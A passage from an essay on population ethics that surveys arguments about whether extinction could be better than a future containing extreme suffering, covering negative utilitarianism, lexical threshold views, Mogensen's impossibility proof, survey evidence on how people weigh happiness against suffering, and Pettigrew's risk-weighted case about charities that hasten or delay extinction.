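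Replacement can make extinction much less of an improvement over torment, but it does not make torment the better outcome. Suppose again that a galaxy of torment is worth −100, and that after extinction there is a 75% chance that another civilisation takes over. If that civilisation would be just as bad, extinction has an expected value of −75, so it prevents only a quarter of the expected suffering. If it would be worth +40, extinction has an expected value of +30. The tormented galaxy would be better than extinction only if the new civilisation were expected to be even worse than the tormented galaxy, with a value below about −133.

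MacAskill's figures are for a humanity that has not yet spread beyond Earth. A civilisation that died out after settling a galaxy might leave animals on many planets. If it left them on 1,000, and each planet independently had a 1% chance of producing another civilisation, at least one almost certainly would. The animals would go on suffering in the meantime. By contrast, a collapse of the vacuum would kill the animals too, and probably leave nowhere for aliens to settle. Two disasters that both count as extinction could therefore leave very different amounts of suffering behind.

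Human extinction might not end the suffering, since an AI that killed everyone could create suffering minds of its own. If the victims in a galaxy of suffering were digital minds, the death of every human might change nothing for them. For this comparison, an empty galaxy must therefore contain nothing that can suffer, which requires much more than human extinction.

### Two permanent outcomes

Extinction is also permanent, so permanence alone cannot make locked-in suffering worse than extinction. Permanence multiplies any difference in value that already exists between the two. If torment has a value of −1 per century and emptiness 0, the difference after a billion years is 10 million. If the inhabitants were mildly contented instead, at +1 per century, the difference would be just as large in favour of survival. Locked-in suffering and extinction also rule out the same good future, so that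 loss gives no reason to prefer either.

Lock-in removes the chance of recovery, which would otherwise be one advantage a suffering civilisation has over an extinct one. And if MacAskill is right about replacements, extinction may be less permanent than lock-in. Another civilisation could eventually arise in an empty galaxy, but a regime that could defend its stars indefinitely would prevent that.

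## Whether happiness elsewhere can make up for extreme suffering

A galaxy of independent settlements would probably contain some extreme suffering but, unlike a galaxy in which almost everyone is miserable, also a great deal of happiness. Whether it is better than an empty galaxy depends on how much weight the happiness gets relative to the suffering.

A small population can represent such a galaxy. It has 900 happy people with a lifetime welfare of +10 each, 500 people just below the zero level at −1 each, and one person at −1,000 whose life is almost all torture. The happy lives total 9,000 and the bad ones −1,500. An empty galaxy has a value of 0.

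| View | Whole population | Without the tortured person |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering count equally | +7,500 | +8,500 |
| Suffering counts three times as much | +4,500 | +7,500 |
| Suffering counts ten times as much | −6,000 | +4,000 |
| Lexical threshold view | Worse than empty, however many happy people there are | +8,500 |
| Negative utilitarianism | −1,500 | −500 |

Happiness and suffering balance in this population if suffering counts six times as much as happiness. MacAskill estimates that bad things count roughly four to ten times as much as good ones, so the population may or may not be worth having. But with ten times as many happy people, it would be clearly good even if suffering counted ten times as much.

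On the lexical threshold view, extra happy people make no difference as long as the tortured person is there. Without that person, someone who holds this view can add up the other lives in the ordinary way. Strict negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so it ranks the population below an empty galaxy even without the tortured person.

### Negative utilitarianism and the end of the world

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that instead of the greatest happiness we should aim for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) with the case of a ruler whose weapon can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Popper's principle would make this the ruler's duty, but we would think it wicked.

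Smart thought the principle had similar results on a smaller scale. By its reasoning, murder would usually benefit the victim, because the toothache and illness ahead of most people far outweigh the brief pain of a dagger in the back. A government could license murders to prevent social chaos. Smart admitted that Popper had two other principles, to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny. But Smart thought we oppose tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and there would be no future misery once the weapon had gone off.

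Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, answers that utilitarians who count happiness have the same problem. Suppose everyone lives in a paradise without any suffering, and somebody could painlessly kill them all and replace them with beings who would be slightly happier in total. Traditional utilitarianism would require the killing. Knutsson finds this harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering, because we accept some killing that prevents harm, such as putting down an injured animal or shooting someone who is about to commit a murder, but there is no such precedent for killing people to make room for happier ones.

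This is a good reply to a traditional utilitarian who uses Smart's case to argue for his own theory. Both theories have the problem because they require whichever act has the best results, and anyone who thinks killing everyone is forbidden can reject both. But the reply doesn't change how negative utilitarianism ranks outcomes. It still ranks a galaxy of blissful people who each get one headache below an empty galaxy, even if the galaxy is empty because nobody ever settled it. A traditional utilitarian would want to replace a happy population only with a happier one.

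Knutsson's more radical answer is that nobody has positive experiences at all. He writes that his own greatest accomplishments brought mainly relief, sometimes with excitement about what to do next, and that neither felt better than neutral. If he is right about everyone, the 900 happy people would have a welfare of zero at most, and even on the total view the population would be worse than an empty galaxy. Most people would describe their best moments differently. Knutsson grants that they may not be mistaken, and thinks the disagreement may be about how we choose to label experiences.

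### Suffering beyond a threshold

The lexical threshold view avoids the problem of the headaches because it holds that only suffering beyond a certain severity is impossible to make up for. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, suggests an hour of torture by electric shock as a possible example. He asks readers to choose between ceasing to exist now and enduring that hour followed by some period of pleasure and other goods. He thinks it is not unreasonable to hold that no amount of good could counterbalance the hour. If so, the best outcome might be for an asteroid to wipe out life on Earth, since the future will contain a great many such hours. Crisp claims only that extinction might be good.

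Crisp's method comes from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who proposed judging an outcome by imagining that you had to live through all the experiences in it. One drawback is that if the torture comes first, people may refuse out of fear of what is about to happen. In a more detailed paper, *Pessimism about the Future*, Crisp acknowledges that someone whose torture is over is more likely to call their life worthwhile than someone with more to come, even if both lives contain the same amounts of torture and happiness. He recommends judging from the outside, without regard to when things happen. The test also treats many lives as one, but in a galaxy of separate people, the tortured person would get none of the happiness meant to make up for the torture.

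The best-known objection to any threshold is that suffering comes in small steps. The forum post *Against negative utilitarianism* uses the example of scalding water, which we can cool a little at a time until it is only slightly unpleasant. At some point, a tiny change in temperature would have to separate pain that enough happiness can outweigh from pain that no amount can. *Pessimism about the Future* considers a similar series of hours, from a sore fingernail to torture. Crisp compares agony to baldness, since we know that a man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair isn't, even if we can't say which hair makes the difference.

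A category can be real without having a clear boundary, as baldness shows. But losing one hair never matters much, whereas crossing the threshold into extreme suffering is supposed to matter more than any number of happy lives. A defender of the threshold could avoid this sudden jump by saying that the happiness needed to make up for suffering grows without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold. Making up for an hour of pain just short of the threshold might then take a thousand happy lives, and making up for an hour of slightly worse pain might take a million. On this view, some suffering just short of the threshold would be nearly as hard to make up for as torture.

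Another objection is that if the hour of torture were split into 3,600 separate seconds and spread over an immensely long and happy life, choosing death to avoid them would seem a mistake, even though they total an hour. Crisp replies that much of what makes torture so bad is dread, humiliation and despair, which need time to develop. That seems right, and it means the separate seconds are not as bad together as the continuous hour, so the objection does not change the threshold.

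### The child in Omelas

Ursula K. Le Guin's short story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) describes a beautiful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, who is kept starving and filthy in a locked room. Most citizens learn to live with this, but a few walk out of the city and never return. Many readers sympathise with those who leave, which might suggest that these readers think no amount of happiness can make up for the child's suffering.

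Mogensen explains the reaction differently. Leaving the city does nothing for the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to take part in something wrong than as an attempt to improve the world. We can think it wrong to use an innocent child for other people's benefit without thinking an empty city would be better. Mogensen then changes the story so that the child lives in a distant country and the city doesn't depend on her suffering, although helping her would still destroy the city's happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that the happiness is too little to justify letting her suffer. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, who considers a similar case by William James, says he still has the reaction when nobody uses the victim as a means.

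Magnus Vinding criticises this use of the story in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*. The child's life is horrific but much less bad than the worst possible suffering, so someone could set the threshold at a worse level of suffering and agree that the city's happiness makes up for the child's life. The changed story also asks us to approve of destroying a happy city, which we might object to for other reasons. Vinding suggests asking instead whether we should create everyone, including the victim, in a world that starts out empty.

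*Pessimism about the Future* describes a case in which you can prevent a world with many billions of lives of excruciating suffering and many billions of very good ones. Some people who would never destroy such a world might hesitate to let it begin. If so, part of their resistance to the lexical view comes from an objection to destruction, or from attachment to things as they are. But the numbers are large on both sides, so someone who gives suffering extra weight without holding the lexical view might hesitate too. A case with one tortured life and a trillion blissful ones would test the lexical view better.

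### An argument for the threshold

Mogensen shows that anyone who accepts five individually plausible principles must also accept the lexical threshold view. He aims to identify the drawbacks of giving up each principle, and doesn't endorse the view himself.

Let [T] be one person with a tortured life and [L] one person whose life is only just below the zero level. Then n[L] is a group of n people with lives like that. A plus sign combines groups, ≻ means "is better than" and ≽ means "is at least as good as". The principles are:

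1. Completeness: we can compare any two populations, so X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. Separability: adding the same people to both sides never changes a ranking, so X ≽ Y exactly when X + Z ≽ Y + Z.
4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. For some m, n[L] ≻ m[T] however large n is.
5. Enough bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones, even if the bad lives are only slightly bad. For any population X and any group Y of good lives, there is some n for which X ≻ X + Y + n[L].

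The fourth principle rules out the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. In Tim Mulgan's version, ten billion long lives of unbroken agony would be better than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living. It mirrors Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, on which a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. The fifth principle reflects the idea that no lives are so wonderful that we should accept unlimited numbers of bad lives for their sake.

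The first half of the proof shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose it isn't. By completeness, there must then be some number k for which

[T] ≽ k[L]

Separability allows us to add one tortured life to both sides:

2[T] ≽ k[L] + [T]

It also allows us to add k slightly bad lives to both sides of the original comparison:

k[L] + [T] ≽ 2k[L]

By transitivity, 2[T] ≽ 2k[L]. Repeating these steps gives 3[T] ≽ 3k[L], and eventually m[T] ≽ mk[L]. For example, if one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad ones, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones. But by the fourth principle, m tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. The supposition is therefore false, and n[L] ≻ [T] for every n.

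The second half brings in happiness. Take any population X and any group Y of happy people. By the fifth principle, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh the happy ones:

X ≻ X + Y + n[L]

We know from the first half that n[L] ≻ [T], so separability gives

X + Y + n[L] ≻ X + Y + [T]

By transitivity,

X ≻ X + Y + [T]

Adding nobody is therefore better than adding one tortured person along with any number of happy people, however happy they would be. For example, an empty galaxy is better than one with a trillion settlements where everyone is blissful except for one person who lives a tortured life.

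### Ways out and what they cost

Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to give up at least one of the five principles. Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Separability is less secure, and the average view violates it, because whether a new person raises the average depends on how well everyone else's life goes. The value of founding a settlement could then depend on the welfare of aliens in a galaxy we will never reach. Parfit objected to this kind of result, writing that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

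#### Giving up completeness

It is more plausible that completeness is false, meaning that some populations are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Without completeness, the first half of the proof fails, but the second half still works for larger numbers of tortured lives. The other four principles imply that some number m of tortured lives would outweigh any amount of happiness.

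If m is ten billion, as in Mulgan's example, this makes little practical difference to a large civilisation. Mogensen cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10^28. For the expected number of tortured lives to be below ten billion, each person's chance of such a life would have to be below one in a billion billion. Even with fewer tortured lives, the optimist does not get what she wants, because the other principles still imply that adding one tortured person and any number of happy ones is never at least as good as adding nobody. It might not be worse either, since the two might be impossible to compare.

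#### Accepting that slightly bad lives add up

A total utilitarian rejects the fourth principle. If a tortured life has a value of −1,000 and a slightly bad one −1, then 1,001 slightly bad lives are worse than one tortured life, and a little over ten trillion are worse than ten billion tortured lives. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends a related claim in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, that enough trivial harms are worse than one person's torture. One argument for such claims proceeds in small steps. A thousand people in slightly milder agony seem worse off overall than one person in full agony, a million people in even milder agony seem worse off than those thousand, and so on down to people who are barely unhappy. If each step holds, then by transitivity enough barely unhappy people are worse off overall than one person in full agony.

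This solution stops a single tortured life from outweighing the happy galaxy, but it makes small harms much more important. There are about 10^16 ants on Earth. If each had a life worth just −0.001, an invented figure, together they would be as bad as ten billion tortured lives at −1,000 each. A civilisation that spread wildlife to many planets could then do more harm than one that built a hell.

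We can also reject the fourth principle without accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion by saying that the tortured population can't be compared with a vast number of slightly bad lives. That requires giving up completeness as well. If we keep the other principles, it still follows that the sudden end of all sentient life would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however many blissful lives that future also contained.

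#### Lives good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones

The remaining option is to give up the fifth principle and say that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. Lexical total utilitarianism does this by giving each life two numbers. The first measures how the life goes in deep and important ways, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second measures more trivial goods and bads. We add up each number separately across the population, and compare the second totals only if the first totals are tied.

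Suppose an excellent life scores (1, 10), a slightly bad one (0, −1) and a tortured one (−1,000, 0). A population of one excellent life and a trillion slightly bad ones is better than nobody, because its first numbers add up to 1. One tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones, as the fourth principle requires. But 1,001 excellent lives are enough to make up for one tortured life, because the first numbers again add up to 1. This view therefore lets happiness compensate for torture without letting slightly bad lives add up to something as bad as torture.

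Its drawback is that we would have to accept a trillion people whose lives are not worth living for the sake of one excellent life. Mogensen thinks the fifth principle deserves more attention than it has had, because a great many actual lives may be slightly bad. A cod can produce a million young, almost all of which die soon after hatching. If the pain of dying outweighs the good in such a short life, the life is not worth living, though it may be only slightly bad if the animal is barely conscious. Lives like these could easily outweigh all the happiness in the world if the fifth principle is true, but if it is false, the best human lives might still make the world good overall.

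The choice between these views affects how a galaxy should be governed. Under the total view, a few tortured lives would be acceptable in a sufficiently happy civilisation, but its animals' welfare would need close attention. Lexical total utilitarianism could reverse those priorities, because enough excellent lives would justify any number of slightly bad animal lives, but each tortured life would need many excellent lives to make up for it.

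### Whether the threshold view favours extinction

Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of the lexical threshold view is its apparent support for extinction. On this view, if at least one tortured person will live in the future, it would be better if nobody new ever existed. We may have other reasons to preserve humanity, and he mentions that the implication could be softened by setting the threshold at suffering so terrible that perhaps nobody will ever experience it for most of a life.

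Vinding argues that the view need not rank extinction above survival. On this view, good lives can't make up for tortured ones, but that leaves open how tortured lives compare with other evils. Someone could hold that killing people against their will is also extremely bad, so that violent extinction would be worse than a future with some torture in it. Humanity might also be about to abolish extreme suffering, and its survival could then be the best way to prevent tortured lives elsewhere. If everyone chose not to have children, extinction would involve no killing, and Vinding thinks it is far from obvious that this would be bad.

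These replies work for the extinction of an existing civilisation, but not for deciding whether humanity should settle the galaxy, because leaving it empty would kill nobody. On the lexical threshold view, a settled galaxy with one tortured life is worse than one that was never settled, unless settlement prevents as much extreme suffering elsewhere.

In *Pessimism about the Future*, Crisp writes that if no good can make up for torture, perhaps we should build probes to wipe out life that involves severe suffering throughout the universe. He stresses that he is not recommending this, only saying that the position is not unreasonable. As evidence against it, he notes that if advanced civilisations tend to discover the moral truth, and the truth is that they should destroy life like ours, it is a little surprising that none has done so.

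### Thresholds and risk

The lexical threshold view ranks outcomes, but the founders of a settlement can't be certain whether it will contain a tortured life. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that any view that gives one consideration absolute priority over another has only three ways to deal with uncertainty, and that all three are bad.

The strictest way to give preventing torture absolute priority is to refuse any risk of it. But every new child has some chance of a tortured life, so this would rule out having children, however happy they would probably be. The most lenient way is to apply the priority only when torture is certain, which it almost never is, so the view would have almost no influence on real decisions. In between, we could choose a threshold of probability, such as 1%, and let the benefits decide whenever the risk is lower.

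Suppose, then, that each of two planned settlements has a 0.6% chance of producing a tortured life, and that both would otherwise be very happy. Each is acceptable by itself. If their risks are independent, founding both carries a risk of about 1.2%, which is not acceptable. Huemer objects that if each of two acts is right whether or not the other is done, doing both can't be wrong. If the risk for each settlement were one in a million, the combined risk would become unacceptable at about 10,000 settlements. Someone approving them one by one would find each acceptable, but someone reviewing the whole plan would have to stop it.

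Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, tries to repair such views. The usual way to give a death or a tortured life absolute priority is to assign it an infinite negative value. But then any chance of it is an infinite expected loss, so a doctor would have no reason to prefer a drug with a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient to one with a 20% chance. Building on work by Chad Lee-Stronach, Smith avoids this by measuring different kinds of value on separate scales, much as lexical total utilitarianism does, and by allowing people to ignore sufficiently small risks. He proposes to judge which risks are small enough to ignore by how abnormal the bad outcome would be rather than by how improbable it is.

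Abnormality doesn't add up as probability does, so two risks that are each small enough to ignore can still be ignored when taken together. This might resolve the case of the two settlements. It is less reassuring for a hundred million settlements, because a tortured life somewhere is almost certain even if it might be abnormal in any one of them. A rule that let us ignore the danger in each settlement would be a poor guide if it also let us ignore the danger across the galaxy.

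### How people weigh happiness against suffering

Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen et al. (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked members of the US public to weigh happiness against suffering. In their first study, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants. Some read that each inhabitant was either extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. On average, they said that about 76% of the inhabitants would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. The others read that every inhabitant had both kinds of experience, and they said on average that about 75% of the time would have to be happy. Both answers mean roughly three times as much happiness as suffering.

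If suffering counts three times as much, the small population of 1,401 people has a value of +4,500 and is well worth having. The participants' answers are also evidence that most people don't hold the lexical threshold view, because someone who thought that no amount of happiness could make up for torture should have asked for a world with no tortured people.

However, torture may be more intense than falling in love, so Caviola and colleagues told 278 people in another study that the happiness and suffering were both mild and equally strong, and that an hour of each would cancel out for anyone who experienced them. The average share of happy people required fell to about 62%, or roughly 1.5 happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51%, which is what someone who gave equal weight to both would say. The average therefore combines the answers of a large group who agree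 with the total view and another group who want much more happiness than suffering.

Another study used a scale from −100, for the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, for the greatest bliss. Its 356 participants did not respond to intensity as any simple weighting would predict:

| Happiness | Suffering | Happy people required, on average | Required on the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme (+100) | Extreme (−100) | 72% | just over 50% |
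| Mild (+1) | Extreme (−100) | 82% | just over 99% |
| Mild (+1) | Mild (−1) | 65% | just over 50% |
| Extreme (+100) | Mild (−1) | 62% | about 1% |

When the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, participants were on average more willing to accept the world than a total utilitarian would be. For example, a world with 820 people at +1 and 180 at −100 has a total of −17,180. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, they asked for far more happy people than a total utilitarian would. Many seemed to want a comfortable majority of happy people and to adjust it only a little for how happy or unhappy everyone was. A ratio of three to one is therefore weak evidence of how much weight they gave to each unit of suffering.

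People may also judge actions differently from outcomes. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study in which 14 people imagined a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give ten other people a minute of equally intense pleasure. None would press it, and all but one said that no number of people enjoying the pleasure would change their mind. Their answers could reflect a lexical view, even though the pain lasts only a minute, but could equally reflect an objection to hurting someone for the benefit of others, as Mogensen suggests about Omelas.

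The asymmetry between happiness and suffering disappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million people with neutral lives. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant equally good, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. People therefore saw adding the happy person as about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad, even though the same public wanted three happy people for every tortured one.

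This instability matters for anyone who uses the results to judge the real world. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the surveyed asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and finds that the total becomes negative. The ratio can be 3, 1.5 or 1 depending on the question, so such a total depends heavily on which ratio one chooses.

Few participants can have known what they were comparing. Crisp quotes the Argentine journalist Jacobo Timerman, who spent months in prison trying to work out how to convey the pain of torture and concluded that it was impossible. Even people who have suffered terribly may be unable to remember it. Harriet Martineau, who had agonising pain from a tumour, wrote that once the pains had gone, "even memory can lay no hold upon them". If she was right, most of us probably underestimate extreme suffering, and asking survey participants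 to imagine it, for a payment of 35 cents, will not correct the error. But bliss beyond anything we have felt would be just as hard to imagine, so our ignorance doesn't clearly favour either side.

Many participants at first thought it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average happiness, which conflicts with the principle that adding a bad life always makes things worse. Participants more strongly preferred the population with higher total happiness when Caviola and colleagues prompted them to reflect.

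## When the mere chance of such a future counts against survival

If humanity survives, it could end up with a happy galaxy or a tormented one, and it cannot simply choose which. The usual argument for survival is that good futures are more likely than bad ones of the same size. Suppose a good future is worth +100, an equally large bad one −100 and extinction 0. If survival brings a 10% chance of the good future, a 1% chance of the bad one, and otherwise a future worth about 0, its expected value is 10 − 1 = 9. The bad future would have to be about as likely as the good one, or much larger, to make survival a mistake.

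*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* gives a reason to think good futures are more likely than bad ones. Our descendants will have powerful tools for getting what they want. They will probably want some of the things we value and many things we are neutral about, but they are very unlikely to want exactly what we think is bad. This is a better reason to doubt that they would be deliberately cruel than to doubt that they would cause suffering as a by-product, which requires only indifference.

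Projecting today's world into space gives a less clear answer. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model of this, total welfare is positive if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human under the first rule and a thousandth under the second, which gives the suffering of small wild animals far more weight.

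Survival might also allow wiser descendants to decide whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give this little weight, because most of the expected suffering is in futures controlled by cruel or indifferent agents, who would make that decision badly.

### Four futures and two charities

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, grants that a happy future is much more likely than a miserable one and still finds an argument for extinction. His unit of value is one year of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure. Ten billion people living like that for a billion years gives a value of 10^19. He considers four futures:

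| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: a billion years of wonderful lives | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling: long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable: a billion years of unremitting suffering | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to either of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion.

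Under expected utility, the happy future contributes 10^19 × 1/100,000 = 10^14, the middling future about 10^11, and the miserable one −10^12. A donation to the Happy Future Fund therefore increases expected value by about a billion units, whereas saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of ordinary life. The miserable future would have to be about a hundred times as bad as the happy one is good to cancel it out.

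### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Not everyone thinks that rational people must maximise expected utility. Pettigrew describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who can visit either a nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species or one where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. Every new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected utility (50 against 49). It still seems reasonable for her to choose the certain 49.

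Risk-weighted expected utility, Buchak's alternative rule, allows this. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it in turn, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with values u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the formula is

u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

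The risk function r turns probabilities into weights, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(x) = x². In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson applies this function to a gamble with equal chances of losing 1 unit and gaining 2. Its expected utility is +1/2, but its risk-weighted value is −1 + (1/2)² × 3 = −1/4. With this function, the risk-weighted value is the average result of playing the gamble twice and keeping only the worse outcome.

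Pettigrew uses a milder function, r(x) = x^1.5. With this function, Sheila would think a 50% chance of seeing 100 species about as good as seeing 35 for certain. The four futures then have the following weights and contributions:

| Future | Contribution to expected utility | Weight under x^1.5 | Contribution to risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^14 | 1 in 32 million | 3.2 × 10^11 |
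| Middling | 10^11 | 98.5% | 10^11 |
| Extinction | 100 | 1.5% | 150 |
| Long and miserable | −10^12 | 1 in 6.7 million | −1.5 × 10^12 |
| **Total** | **about 10^14** | | **about −10^12** |

The total is now negative, and the ranking of the two charities reverses. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises the risk-weighted value by about 9 million units, and a donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers it by about as much.

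Caution mainly reduces the weight the donor gives to the happy future. That weight is about 300 times smaller than the future's probability, because raising a number to the power of 1.5 means multiplying it by its square root. The weight on the miserable future rises to only 1.5 times its probability.

Pettigrew offers this as a challenge and doesn't advise anyone to fund human extinction. Many people will conclude that the theory of value behind the model must be wrong, or that morality isn't only about consequences. Pettigrew himself says he doesn't know what to conclude.

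### How much depends on the numbers

Some changes to the model don't alter the result. Pettigrew finds that with an exponent of 1.5 or more, the extinction charity stays ahead whatever the initial probability of extinction. Counting animals and digital minds, or assuming that humanity settles space, can strengthen the argument, because the miserable future would then contain more victims. Art and science might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse, but the extinction charity stays ahead even if they make the happy future two and a half times as good, or eight times as good for a donor with an exponent of 1.6.

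The result is much more sensitive to the probabilities of the two extreme futures. If the miserable future had a probability of 1 in 30 million instead of 1 in 10 million, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 would support survival again. Nobody can estimate the probability of a billion-year tyranny that precisely.

The donor's choice also depends on the happy future being very unlikely. If both futures become more likely, but the happy one stays a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the same donor prefers the Happy Future Fund once the happy future's probability is above about 1 in 10,000. For a more cautious donor, with r(x) = x², the threshold is about 1 in 100. Someone who thinks humanity has a fair chance of a wonderful future can therefore be quite cautious and still want humanity to survive.

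### Whose caution should count

So far, the argument applies only to cautious donors. Pettigrew extends it to all donors with the example of eight hikers roped together on a mountain. Their leader must decide, without time to consult the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section where a fall would badly injure them all. They all care equally about reaching the summit and avoiding injury, but five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because when a decision could harm other people, we should use their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. Most people are cautious, and future people probably will be too, so even a bold donor should choose cautiously on their behalf.

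This develops an idea from Buchak's *Weighing the risks of climate change*, which argues that climate policy should put more weight on the worse possible consequences while still giving some weight to the better ones. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that Buchak thinks it reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. A five-to-one weighting corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6, so Pettigrew's 1.5 is well within the limit.

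When we don't know people's attitudes to risk, Buchak says we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far. A reasonable person might be cautious enough to oppose all nuclear power, but a government may still build a nuclear power station if the great majority think the benefits outweigh the dangers.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk unless we are their elected representatives or legal proxies. They suggest a simpler reason for the leader to turn back: she should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally is.

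They also ask what an attitude to risk is. If it is just a person's way of pursuing their goals, we have little reason to adopt it when deciding what would be good for them. But it can conflict with impartiality if it is part of what is good for them. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the risk function r(x) = x², and we must choose between two policies. A small benefit is worth 1 and a large one is worth 10.

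| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A:** Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Policy A:** Bob | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Policy B:** Ann | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| **Policy B:** Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ann prefers policy A because it gives her a guaranteed benefit. Bob will probably get nothing under either policy, so he also prefers A, which gives him a chance of the large benefit. Yet whatever happens, both policies give the same benefits and can differ only in who gets them. An impartial person would have no reason to prefer either policy, even though everyone affected prefers A.

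Mogensen uses a similar case against Pettigrew. If we consider Ann and Bob's attitudes to risk out of respect for them, we should presumably choose the policy they both want. But Pettigrew's method adds up everyone's welfare before applying any caution, so it treats the policies as equally good. Pettigrew replies in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we have to justify to people the risk attitude we use, not the choice it leads to. A utilitarian already knows that outcomes are as good as their total welfare, and only needs to settle how to handle uncertainty. Mogensen finds this unpersuasive because, if we chose B, we could hardly defend ourselves to Ann and Bob by saying we had used their own risk function, since B would have been just as acceptable under any other.

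#### People who may never exist

Future people create a further difficulty, known as the non-identity problem, because our choices affect who they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or her stable thirties. The earlier child would have equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child, who would be a different person, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other, because caution favors the certain satisfactory life and love of risk favors the gamble.

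One answer is to judge each option by the attitudes to risk of the people who would exist if we chose it. But then a parent might have to raise a child in a slightly worse place because children who grow up there are more willing to take risks. To avoid this problem, Pettigrew suggests that we should be cautious if every population that might exist would be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every population would be cautious, and point out that the same problems arise if some are more cautious than others.

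Mogensen thinks the difficulty is more basic. To work out how good a gamble is for a particular person, we need to know her welfare in every possible outcome, and she has no welfare in outcomes where she doesn't exist. We could consider only people who are certain to exist, but that would exclude almost everyone in the far future.

These are strong objections to the claim that everyone should choose cautiously on behalf of future people. They don't affect donors who are cautious themselves, because they don't need to rely on anyone else's attitude to risk.

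### Reducing the risk of misery directly

Even a very cautious donor has a better option than extinction. The long miserable future might come about through permanent totalitarianism, for example, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working to prevent directly. Suppose a donor can remove a one-in-a-billion chance of the miserable future. Whatever the donor's attitude to risk, replacing that chance with a chance of the middling future is better than replacing it with a chance of extinction, because the middling future is better than extinction.

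In one version of Pettigrew's model, both charities also spend money on making better futures more likely. Suppose they double the probability of the happy future and reduce that of the miserable one. For a donor with an exponent of 1.7, the Happy Future Fund becomes the better choice once the miserable future is about a fifth as likely as before. With an exponent of 2, the extinction charity is still the better choice when the miserable future is a ninth as likely, but on the same figures it no longer is at a tenth. Pettigrew considers this a very dramatic change of priorities. So large a reduction may also be unachievable, since threats such as totalitarianism could return after people have overcome them. But the model implies that enough success in preventing misery would remove a cautious person's reason for wanting extinction.

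Trying to cause extinction could also make misery more likely. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, concedes that its method would work only if everyone took part and nobody conceived by accident. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh therefore expect that any realistic attempt would use war, climate change or dangerous AI. Each could leave survivors in a worse world, with less cooperation between countries or with machines in control.

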